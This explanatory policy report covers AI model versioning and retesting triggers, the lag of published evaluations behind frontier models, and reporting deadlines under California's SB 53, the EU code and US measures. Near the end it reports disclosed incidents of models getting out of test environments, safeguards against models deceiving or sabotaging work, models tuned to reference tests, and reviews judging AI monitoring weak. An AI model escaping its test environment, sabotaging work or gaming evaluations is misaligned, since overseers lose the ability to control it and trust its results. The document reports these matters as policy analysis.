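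### Hashes and disclosed precision

Companies could reduce the need for such detective work by publishing an identifier that changes whenever the model does. One such identifier is a content hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file produces a different code. Replicate, one of the seven hosting services, identifies each deployed version by a content hash and keeps older versions available, so a researcher can record the hash during a test and later request the same version.

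Abraham and Bucknall conclude that fixed identifiers are technically possible, since Replicate already uses them. These identifiers would be easy to adopt for files, but a hash covers only what the company includes in the calculation, so a hash of the weights would stay the same if OpenAI changed a system prompt or a router. Outsiders who don't have a closed model's weights can't compute the hash, so they have to trust that the company is running the version it names.

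Together AI also publishes the numerical precision of each model. It serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4. Groq hosts the same model but doesn't disclose its precision. None of the other six hosts publishes equivalent details. Publishing the precision takes little effort, and it would help a researcher explain why one model gets different scores on two services.

### When a change should require a new test

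Retesting a model after every small change would take too long, and testing it only at launch would miss later problems. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each of which creates a different duty.

| Trigger | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
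| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool or computing budget | Log the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would bring the most new information, because companies often change these parts and existing rules mostly cover the model itself. It also doesn't require anyone to judge how much behaviour has changed. However, the paper's list of components omits the weights, so a company could retrain a model slightly without disclosing it if the effects stayed below the other two thresholds. Adding the weights to the list would require companies to disclose such retraining.

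Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a company could optimise its model for the reference tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. They suggest replacing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which would reduce the problem without eliminating it. A company can also overlook a change, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. The component trigger is harder to game this way, but it depends on the company reporting its changes honestly.

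They also accept that the thresholds are a matter of choice, and offer theirs only as illustrations. If the threshold is too low, normal variation between runs will trigger full evaluations of a model that hasn't changed. Testers who already have only a few days before a launch would then have even less time for new models. If the threshold is too high, users may get a noticeably different model with an outdated report.

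A rule would also have to specify which earlier version to compare each update with. Suppose a company must repeat its evaluation when the refusal rate moves by five percentage points, and six updates each lower the rate by one point. If the company compares each version only with the one before, it never has to repeat the evaluation, even though the rate has fallen by six points. It would have to do so at the fifth update if it compared each version with the last fully tested one.

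Even a well-chosen threshold can require more testing than a change warrants. Repairing the image fault in GPT-6 Sol might have raised its scores enough to require a full evaluation, although the customers most affected needed only new image tests. A sensible rule would let the company retest only the abilities that the repair could have affected, provided it explained why the others did not need retesting.

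### When the terms of service discourage testing

Independent researchers could check many of these changes themselves, but a company's terms of service may deter them. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions that could affect benchmarking at six of the nine companies. Cohere's terms expressly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which might also cover some tests.

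The scorecard treats both kinds of restriction alike, but they probably differ a good deal in practice. An academic who compares models and sells nothing has little reason to worry about a clause on competitors, but an explicit ban on benchmarking applies to academics too. The figure of six is therefore better read as the number of companies whose terms might deter some testers, not the number that forbid independent tests.

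Companies sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and the press reported at the time that benchmarking was among the concerns. That dispute was between direct rivals, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a university. But a small testing company that also sells AI software could reasonably worry about losing access, especially if that would disrupt its other work.

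A company can also publish a lot about its models while restricting tests of them. Cohere had the highest percentage score of the nine, slightly ahead of OpenAI because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere. Together AI, the only host to disclose precision, also bans benchmarking in its terms.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal exemption for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. The non-commercial condition would need careful wording, because many professional auditors charge for their work.

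## Independent studies of models that have already been replaced

Researchers who test a model independently often publish their results after its developer has released a better one. They have to choose the model, get funding, obtain ethical approval if the study involves people, run the tests, write the paper and wait for reviewers. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) estimates that a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication. Developers replace a model family every six to nine months.

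Simpler studies take less time, but their authors still wait for journals to publish them. *Frontier Lag*, the audit by David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, uses 97 days as the typical wait from submission to publication in science, 155 in coding, 189 in medicine and 231 in education. Other people then cite a published study for years, and may read only its abstract.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

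A count of months can't show how far behind a study is, because models improve at an uneven pace and a company may release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which predicts a model's result on a benchmark as:

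result = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly results rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Researchers estimate all the values together from overlapping results, so they can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

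Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Only differences between models are meaningful, and the same difference can look large on one test and tiny on another. For example, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at about 129 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 139. GPT-4o got 6% and Claude got 58% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition, but they got 0% and 3% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. The formula gives nearly the same results for the mock competition with α = 0.3 and D = 138.

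Gringras and Salahshoor compare the 10.45-point gap with the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5; the gap is about 1.3 times as large. Anthropic released those two models nine months apart, and Opus also belongs to a higher tier of the company's range. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests, so 10 points would correspond to about a fourfold increase.

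Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. The index doesn't directly measure ability in medicine, law or teaching, so a doctor can't convert a 10-point gap into a number of missed diagnoses.

### How the gap grows before anyone cites the paper

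In a hypothetical study, a hospital team decides in January 2025 to test the latest version of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI scores at 129.4 points. The table compares it with the public model that Epoch AI scores highest at each later step of the study. The example assumes a 189-day wait for publication, which is typical in medicine.

| Date | Step | Best model on the index | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
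| 15 January 2025 | The team chooses GPT-4o | o1 | 13.3 |
| 16 June 2025 | It runs the tests | o3-pro | 18.2 |
| 1 September 2025 | It submits the paper | GPT-5 | 20.6 |
| 9 March 2026 | The journal publishes it | GPT-5.4 Pro | 29.2 |
| 1 July 2026 | A clinical guideline cites it | Claude Fable 5 | 33.1 |

The team chose a model weaker than o1, so it was 13 points behind before it had tested anything. It may have had good reasons, such as the price or the hospital's existing contract. The other 20 points came from newer models. The wait for the journal added almost 9 points, and the five months of preparation added about 5. A reader of the guideline sees a paper from the same year and has little reason to suspect how old the model is.

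### The audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the day of the test, 18.2 points in this example. Their main figure therefore reflects which models researchers choose and leaves out most of the wait for publication.

The audit searched OpenAlex, a large catalogue of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched words such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". The search produced 112,303 candidates. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. If a paper tested several models, the audit counted the best one.

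The researchers could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available. The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, while the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year. The models tested in papers were therefore improving too, but only about two thirds as fast.

The growth was uneven. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, only 2.21 for those from 2024, and 14.01 for those from 2025 onward. The models probably explain much of this pattern. GPT-3.5 was the most common choice in 2023, and researchers then moved to GPT-4, which was still close to the top of the index in early 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Extending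 the average of 4.07 points into the future assumes steady growth, which the past figures don't show.

The researchers also had trouble identifying each paper's main model. Two people checked a sample and chose the same model only 72% of the time. The audit's protocol required a pause at that level of agreement, but the researchers carried on because they had relied on a different calculation that gave a passing score. They later tried other rules for choosing the main model, and the median stayed between 10.45 and 14.01. The error is embarrassing but probably doesn't change the main finding.

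### When a paper states its test date

Missing test dates are a bigger problem. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those stated when the tests took place. For every other paper, they assumed by default that testing took place 180 days before publication. If the hospital team left out its date, this method would date its tests to 10 September 2025 instead of 16 June. GPT-5 came out between those dates, so the recorded gap would be 20.6 points instead of 18.2.

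For the 746 papers with both a stated date and a usable index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. At least a quarter of them had no gap. The main figure also depends heavily on the assumed delay between testing and publication. It falls to 3.83 points if the delay is a year and rises to 14.84 if there is no delay.

The smaller figure may not hold for the whole literature, because papers that state a date differ from the rest in other ways. Medical papers state one far more often than coding papers (28% compared with 5%), and the papers with available full text come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. Authors careful enough to state a date may also choose better models. But the 10.45 figure should be quoted with the caveat that it depends on guessed dates for most papers. The growth of the gap is better established, because the gap widened under every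 delay the researchers tried, by 1.83 to 6.03 points a year.

Vague names also inflate the gap. When a paper named only "ChatGPT", the audit assumed GPT-3.5, even in 2025, when ChatGPT ran much better models. The researchers found 189 such papers whose full text identified the model. In 119 of them, the real model was closer to the frontier than the audit had assumed, and in none was it further away. Assuming instead that "ChatGPT" meant the best OpenAI model available in the product at the time lowers the overall median to 2.21 points, but this is too generous because many users had no access to that model. Assigning a likely model by date gives a median of 9.01 points.

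### Older models, cheaper models and missing settings

A study can fall behind because its model is old, because it tested a cheap model when a better one from the same family was available, or because it ran a good model in a weak setting. Each problem has a different solution, so it helps to measure them separately.

Cheap models can already be far behind when they are released. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, although OpenAI released them within two weeks of each other. A paper that reports results for "GPT-5.5" could be about either model.

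In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers whose authors could have used a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they tested. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. But the audit selected these papers because a stronger model existed, so the difference had to be positive. A single pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accounts for 2,588 of the papers, and the audit dates the two models exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 puts the pair one day outside the limit, and excluding it lowers the median to 8.54. The result is good evidence that many researchers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 existed, but weak evidence about cheap models in general.

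Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the mock mathematics competition without extended reasoning and 78% with it, according to Epoch AI. Only 21% of the full papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. Among papers that tested a model able to use tools, 5.6% reported whether the model had access to any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied. That proportion has risen from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

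The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a whole, and this is becoming more common. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" may have no way to tell that the study used a cheap model with its reasoning turned off.

### Medical research from 2023 to 2026

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the delay in medical research. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, an index of medical literature. For the 5,775 with a usable model name in the title or abstract, they calculated the evaluation lag, counting from the release of the newest model named. The average rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08, or from four months to about eighteen.

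Some increase was inevitable. If a developer stops updating a model family, studies of that family fall behind by one more quarter every quarter. The researchers therefore calculated what would have happened if medical studies had kept the same mix of model families as in 2023. Families that still received updates would have become less dated than the rest, but the average lag would still have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter. The actual rise was 0.329. The share of the drift that newer choices offset is:

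1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 ≈ 0.56

Because researchers moved to newer model families, the average lag grew by about four months a year instead of nine. The move offset 56% of the drift, with a margin of error from 50% to 65%. Researchers would have had to offset all of it to keep the lag constant. The estimate also depends on the starting point, and rises to 65% with only the first quarter of 2023 as the baseline.

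Bin Tareaf and colleagues' method of assigning dates makes some lags too short and others too long. A study that names GPT-4 gets the date of the newest GPT-4 release before publication, so its lag is too short if it used the original version. They treat any mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, which makes the lag too long unless the abstract also names a newer model. Their list of releases includes none from 2026, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released models in the first half of that year, so some lags in the last two quarters are also too long. The lag was already rising before 2026, but the figure of 6.08 quarters is rough.

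### Why randomised trials test older models

After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models 4.6 quarters older than other studies did. They concluded that the choice of model explained this, not the length of the trials, as they had expected. Of the 58 trials with a measurable lag, 36 (62%) tested a model family with no new release since the start of 2024, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials lagged only 0.02 quarters more than other studies. The researchers infer that trials could be much more current if their designers chose models better.

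That last comparison includes only 22 trials. The researchers admit that so few could reveal only a large difference, and that some effect of trial length may remain.

More trials wouldn't solve the problem, because the dating method doesn't show how long a trial took. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4. Suppose a team tests the original version, from early 2023, and publishes in the last quarter of 2025. The model is eleven quarters old, but the method dates it from OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in the second quarter of 2025 and records a lag of two quarters. A slow trial looks almost as current as a quick one if the model's family has since been updated.

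Slow trials are also more likely to end up in the discontinued group. A team that chose ChatGPT in February 2023 was using one of the newest models available, but if its trial came out in 2025, the study counts the trial as a test of a discontinued family. Even a careful choice of models doesn't guarantee a current result. Newer models had overtaken the ones in the biology trial by Hong et al. before the paper appeared.

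The study therefore shows that medical trials tend to involve older models, but it doesn't show whether researchers chose outdated models or worked so slowly that newer ones came out before they finished. Finding out would require comparing each trial's model with the best one available on the date the trial was registered.

### Whether the findings still hold

Gringras and Salahshoor raise the main objection to their own audit, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Neither study repeated any of the old tests on newer models, so neither shows how many published conclusions are now wrong.

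If old models were making AI look worse than it is, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The audit found no significant difference. Old models could still explain some negative results, since even a small lag behind the frontier can reverse a result, but the finding is evidence against the idea that researchers get bad results for AI mainly by choosing especially old models.

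The frontier may also be the wrong comparison. A hospital that uses GPT-5.5 Instant needs a study of that model, even though the audit would have counted such a study as 18 points behind the frontier in May 2026. The researchers had planned to repeat their analysis with only reasonably priced models, but they lacked the historical prices.

Findings that AI can do something should last much longer than findings that it can't. A newer model will usually succeed at a task that an older one could do, although there are exceptions. Epoch AI's estimate for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, is about four points below its estimate for the March version. But a finding that AI fails at a task can be out of date within months. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o got 6% on the mock mathematics competition, and nine months later GPT-5 got 91%.

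Findings about people may stay valid longer than findings about what models can't do. If doctors accept a model's mistakes because it sounds confident, they may still do so with a more accurate model, and may check its answers even less. But the harm also depends on how often the model is wrong, which has to be measured again. Rates of bias, invented references and unsafe advice also need new measurements, because a developer can change them with one update. A study's questions and grading method can often be reused on a new model even when its numbers are out of date.

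### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a list of 13 items that authors should report, including the exact model, the dates of the tests, the reasoning settings, the tools and the number of runs. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it lacked any of three items:

- the exact name of the model version;
- whether the paper's claims concern the best models, the models in common use or a particular tier, consistent with the model it tested;
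- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode.

This would take about two sentences in most papers, and it would have removed much of the guesswork from the audit itself. However, the test date isn't one of the three items, even though missing dates are the main reason the audit's result is so uncertain. Requiring the date too would add only a few words. The separate specification for journals requires the version and the date, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

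A checklist helps only if journals enforce it. CONSORT-AI, a standard for medical trials, already requires the version of the algorithm, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found version details or an equivalent in only half of the trials that named a model. They searched only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may give the version more often. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals by Ji Su Ko and colleagues, in which 96.9% gave the model version but only about half gave the date of the tests. Better reporting doesn't make the tested model any newer, but it lets readers judge whether the result applies to the model they use.

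### Trials in which the model can be replaced

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials treat the model as a replaceable part. A trial would test a service, such as AI summaries that a doctor checks, and the team would switch to a newer model when one became available. They haven't tried this, and their paper gives few details of how it would work.

Suppose a trial gives doctors AI summaries for 600 patients and changes the model twice, so that each model covers 200 patients. The researchers can use all 600 patients to estimate whether the service works on average. For any single model, the margin of error is about 1.7 times larger (the square root of 3), so they may not be able to tell whether the newest version is better or worse than the first. They would also need a comparison group throughout, because doctors get better at using the summaries with practice, and that improvement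 would otherwise be attributed to the last model.

The team would have to write the rules for switching models before the trial starts. It could require each new model to pass a fixed safety test, and record which version each patient's doctor used. This design suits a hospital that intends to keep upgrading and wants to know whether the service is worth having, but it is less suitable for a regulator that has to approve one particular version.

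Many studies don't involve patients, so their authors could rerun the same questions on a current model just before publication. Bin Tareaf and colleagues take a similar approach to their survey, publishing the code so that others can update it.

### Paying for access

Gringras and Salahshoor also want funders to pay for access to the best models. They argue that grants that leave this out may push independent researchers towards free or older versions while a few wealthy laboratories test the best ones. Cost also affected their own choice of model. They had planned to use a small OpenAI model to read the papers, but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because it cost about 7% as much per token.

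But the audit didn't record why researchers chose their models or how much funding they had. A team that asks a model a few hundred questions may already be able to afford a better one, and may be using an old one because it started its study early or wants to compare its results with previous work. Funders could test whether price matters by offering free access to newer models to a random half of their grant holders and comparing which models the two groups test. Free access would help with the 13 points the hospital team lost by choosing GPT-4o, but not with the six months its paper spent at the journal.

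## Laws and commitments that set a date for AI reports

The promises that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for a model's report. California's law SB 53 now requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a report by the time customers or partners can use the model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The EU also sets a deadline, but the full report goes to officials and may never reach the public.

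### What California requires

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Later fine-tuning and the training of any older model the developer built on count towards the total. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or begun to. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

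| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment |
| Add summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played | Large developers | Before or at deployment |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days, with reasons |
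| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

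A system card counts as the report if it has the required contents. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to a few partners can therefore trigger the reporting requirement weeks before the public launch.

The reports don't have to contain much. The developer of Tern, the hypothetical model from the start of this account, would have to list the languages Tern supports but not how well it performs in each, so the hospital could see Spanish listed without learning that nobody had tested the model in Spanish. The risk summaries cover only catastrophes, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. They don't cover ordinary medical errors, bias or flattery. The developer may also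 redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the full version for five years and describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

The summaries on internal use cover the time before release, which launch reports miss. Tern's staff worked with checkpoint A for 42 days before the release. If Tern sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the state would learn on 31 March of any risk assessment covering those days, three weeks after customers got the model. The public wouldn't learn of it, because the summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law.

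Only the Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but they don't face this penalty if they fail to. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01% of that revenue. A fine that small won't by itself make a company postpone a launch, though a public lawsuit might.

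### Who decides that a model has changed

SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer has to describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to publish how they decide.

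There are reasons to let companies decide which changes require a new report. A legislature would struggle to write a threshold that still made sense two years later, and outsiders can at least hold a company to a test it has published. But a company could adopt a test that almost no change would meet. If it counted only changes that raise the risk of catastrophe, for example, OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users would almost certainly not have required a new report. The law also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare with, or require the report to name a snapshot. When Tern's alias moves to a new version on 27 April, whether customers get a new report depends on the developer's own test.

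### Two early cases

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about safeguards for a model whose report was on time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and published the system card the same day. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber security capability under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. It argued that the framework required special safeguards at that level, in case the model acted deceptively or sabotaged work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

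OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts. It acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous and said it would clarify the wording.

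The argument was about safeguards, not the publication date. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework, so the case depends on what OpenAI's framework meant. OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff intended. Still, a company that writes an ambiguous rule and then chooses the reading that lets it launch is not in a strong position, especially when it has no direct test for the ability in question. Publishing the system card promptly did help, because it gave the Midas Project the facts it needed within days of the launch.

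A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write weaker ones. Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety framework. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. In the exchange, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. A company may want a stricter law for everyone and still limit what it can be punished for under the current one.

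Grok 4.5 is a better test of the deadline, since its model card came about six days after the first outside use. The company easily meets the revenue threshold, because xAI is now part of SpaceX and the law counts affiliates. Grok 4.5 probably also meets the training threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, since Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, released a year earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

Even if it is, a late model card doesn't prove a violation. SpaceXAI could have met the deadline with a short web page containing the required items and summaries, and published the full card later. Without such a page, it would have missed the deadline. Only the Attorney General could seek a penalty for that.

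Lawmakers seem to have expected this uncertainty. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed which companies the law should cover as one of California's open design choices. A one-sentence requirement that developers state whether a model is above the threshold would settle most cases like Grok 4.5.

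### What the EU's AI Office receives

In the EU, the deadlines for reports on the most capable models are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

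A signatory gives its model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report. The interim report can leave out the detailed evidence, but it must explain why the company thinks the release is acceptable and how the model changes the overall risks.

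The code also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. If Tern's developer had signed, its calendar would look like this:

| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of a 20-business-day evaluation that ends before the release | 9 February |
| Release, with the full report due | 9 March |
| Full report due if the AI Office accepts a delay | 30 March |
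| Updated report due, if Tern is still among the company's most capable models | 9 September |

Tern's outside tester had only 15 business days, all of them on checkpoint A. A full 20 business days on checkpoint B would have moved the release to 30 March. The 20-day figure in the code is guidance, so a company can argue that less time was enough, for instance because it had already tested a very similar model.

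Signatories must update the report earlier if something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change requires an update, they must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. They then have five business days to give the AI Office the revised report. The six-monthly update has exceptions, including for a model whose capabilities and behaviour haven't changed. These rules are much more detailed than SB 53's "substantially modified", although the company still judges first whether a change matters.

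Almost none of these requirements produce a document the hospital can read. The code calls for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore meet every EU deadline with a publication lag of several months, or publish a good system card on launch day and still send its official report late.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

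### New York, Illinois and the federal government

California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies will probably write one report that satisfies every state, so the strictest requirement may become the norm.

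Congress could override all of these laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace much state law with federal rules.

The federal government's involvement in 2026 has mostly concerned access to models, not publication. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Thirty days would be more than four times the week that CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.6, and slightly longer than the EU's 20 business days. The government's access period would also end before partners get the model, while the release can still be changed.

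OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It first gave the model to a small group of vetted partners whose details it had shared with the authorities, then released it publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. OpenAI also said such a process should not become permanent, because it kept the model from developers, businesses and security professionals who could benefit from it.

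According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and the company disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. An order like this can stop people using a model overnight without giving them any new information about it.

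Companies have also had trouble finding out what the government expects, and they can't plan their testing around requirements they haven't seen. In early August, officials met the largest AI companies at the White House to end the confusion over the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the resulting rulebook was not public and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

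On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive all their reports.

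The accord sets no date for any of this and includes no promise to publish the results. It has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

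The accord could still do some good. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed recent incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An auditor who looks at a company's controls all year might catch such a fault sooner than one who gets a model for three days. But the accord is a weaker way to shorten the delay in public documentation than the earlier voluntary commitments, which at least promised the public a report.

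### Reports on a company instead of a model

A launch report covers a single model at the time of its release, but some of the most worrying risks come from models that a company uses internally and may never release. An alternative is to report on the whole company at regular intervals. Anthropic adopted this approach in early 2026 with a new version of its safety framework, under which it publishes a risk report every three to six months in addition to system cards. It also aims to have outsiders review these reports in public. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the risk reports among the most important parts of the framework, but warns that Anthropic can change any part of the framework and that readers should treat it as a plan, not a set of commitments.

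Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which describes the situation on 15 July, covers an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic did not plan to release this model, so it would never have had a launch report. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The report also disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of a new model before its launch could easily miss this fault because it lay in how the company ran its service. The disclosure was still slow, coming about four months after the lapse ended.

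METR reviewed the misalignment section and published its opinion on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Relying on the models' limited abilities makes the conclusion less reassuring, since it gets weaker as new models become more capable.

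Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its evidence. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

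Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

External reviews take a while to appear:

| What METR examined | Date of the report, or end of the period covered | METR's publication | Days between |
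|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 |
| Misalignment risks at four companies | 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | 14 August | 20 October | 67 |
| Automated research section of the same report | 14 August | 5 November | 83 |

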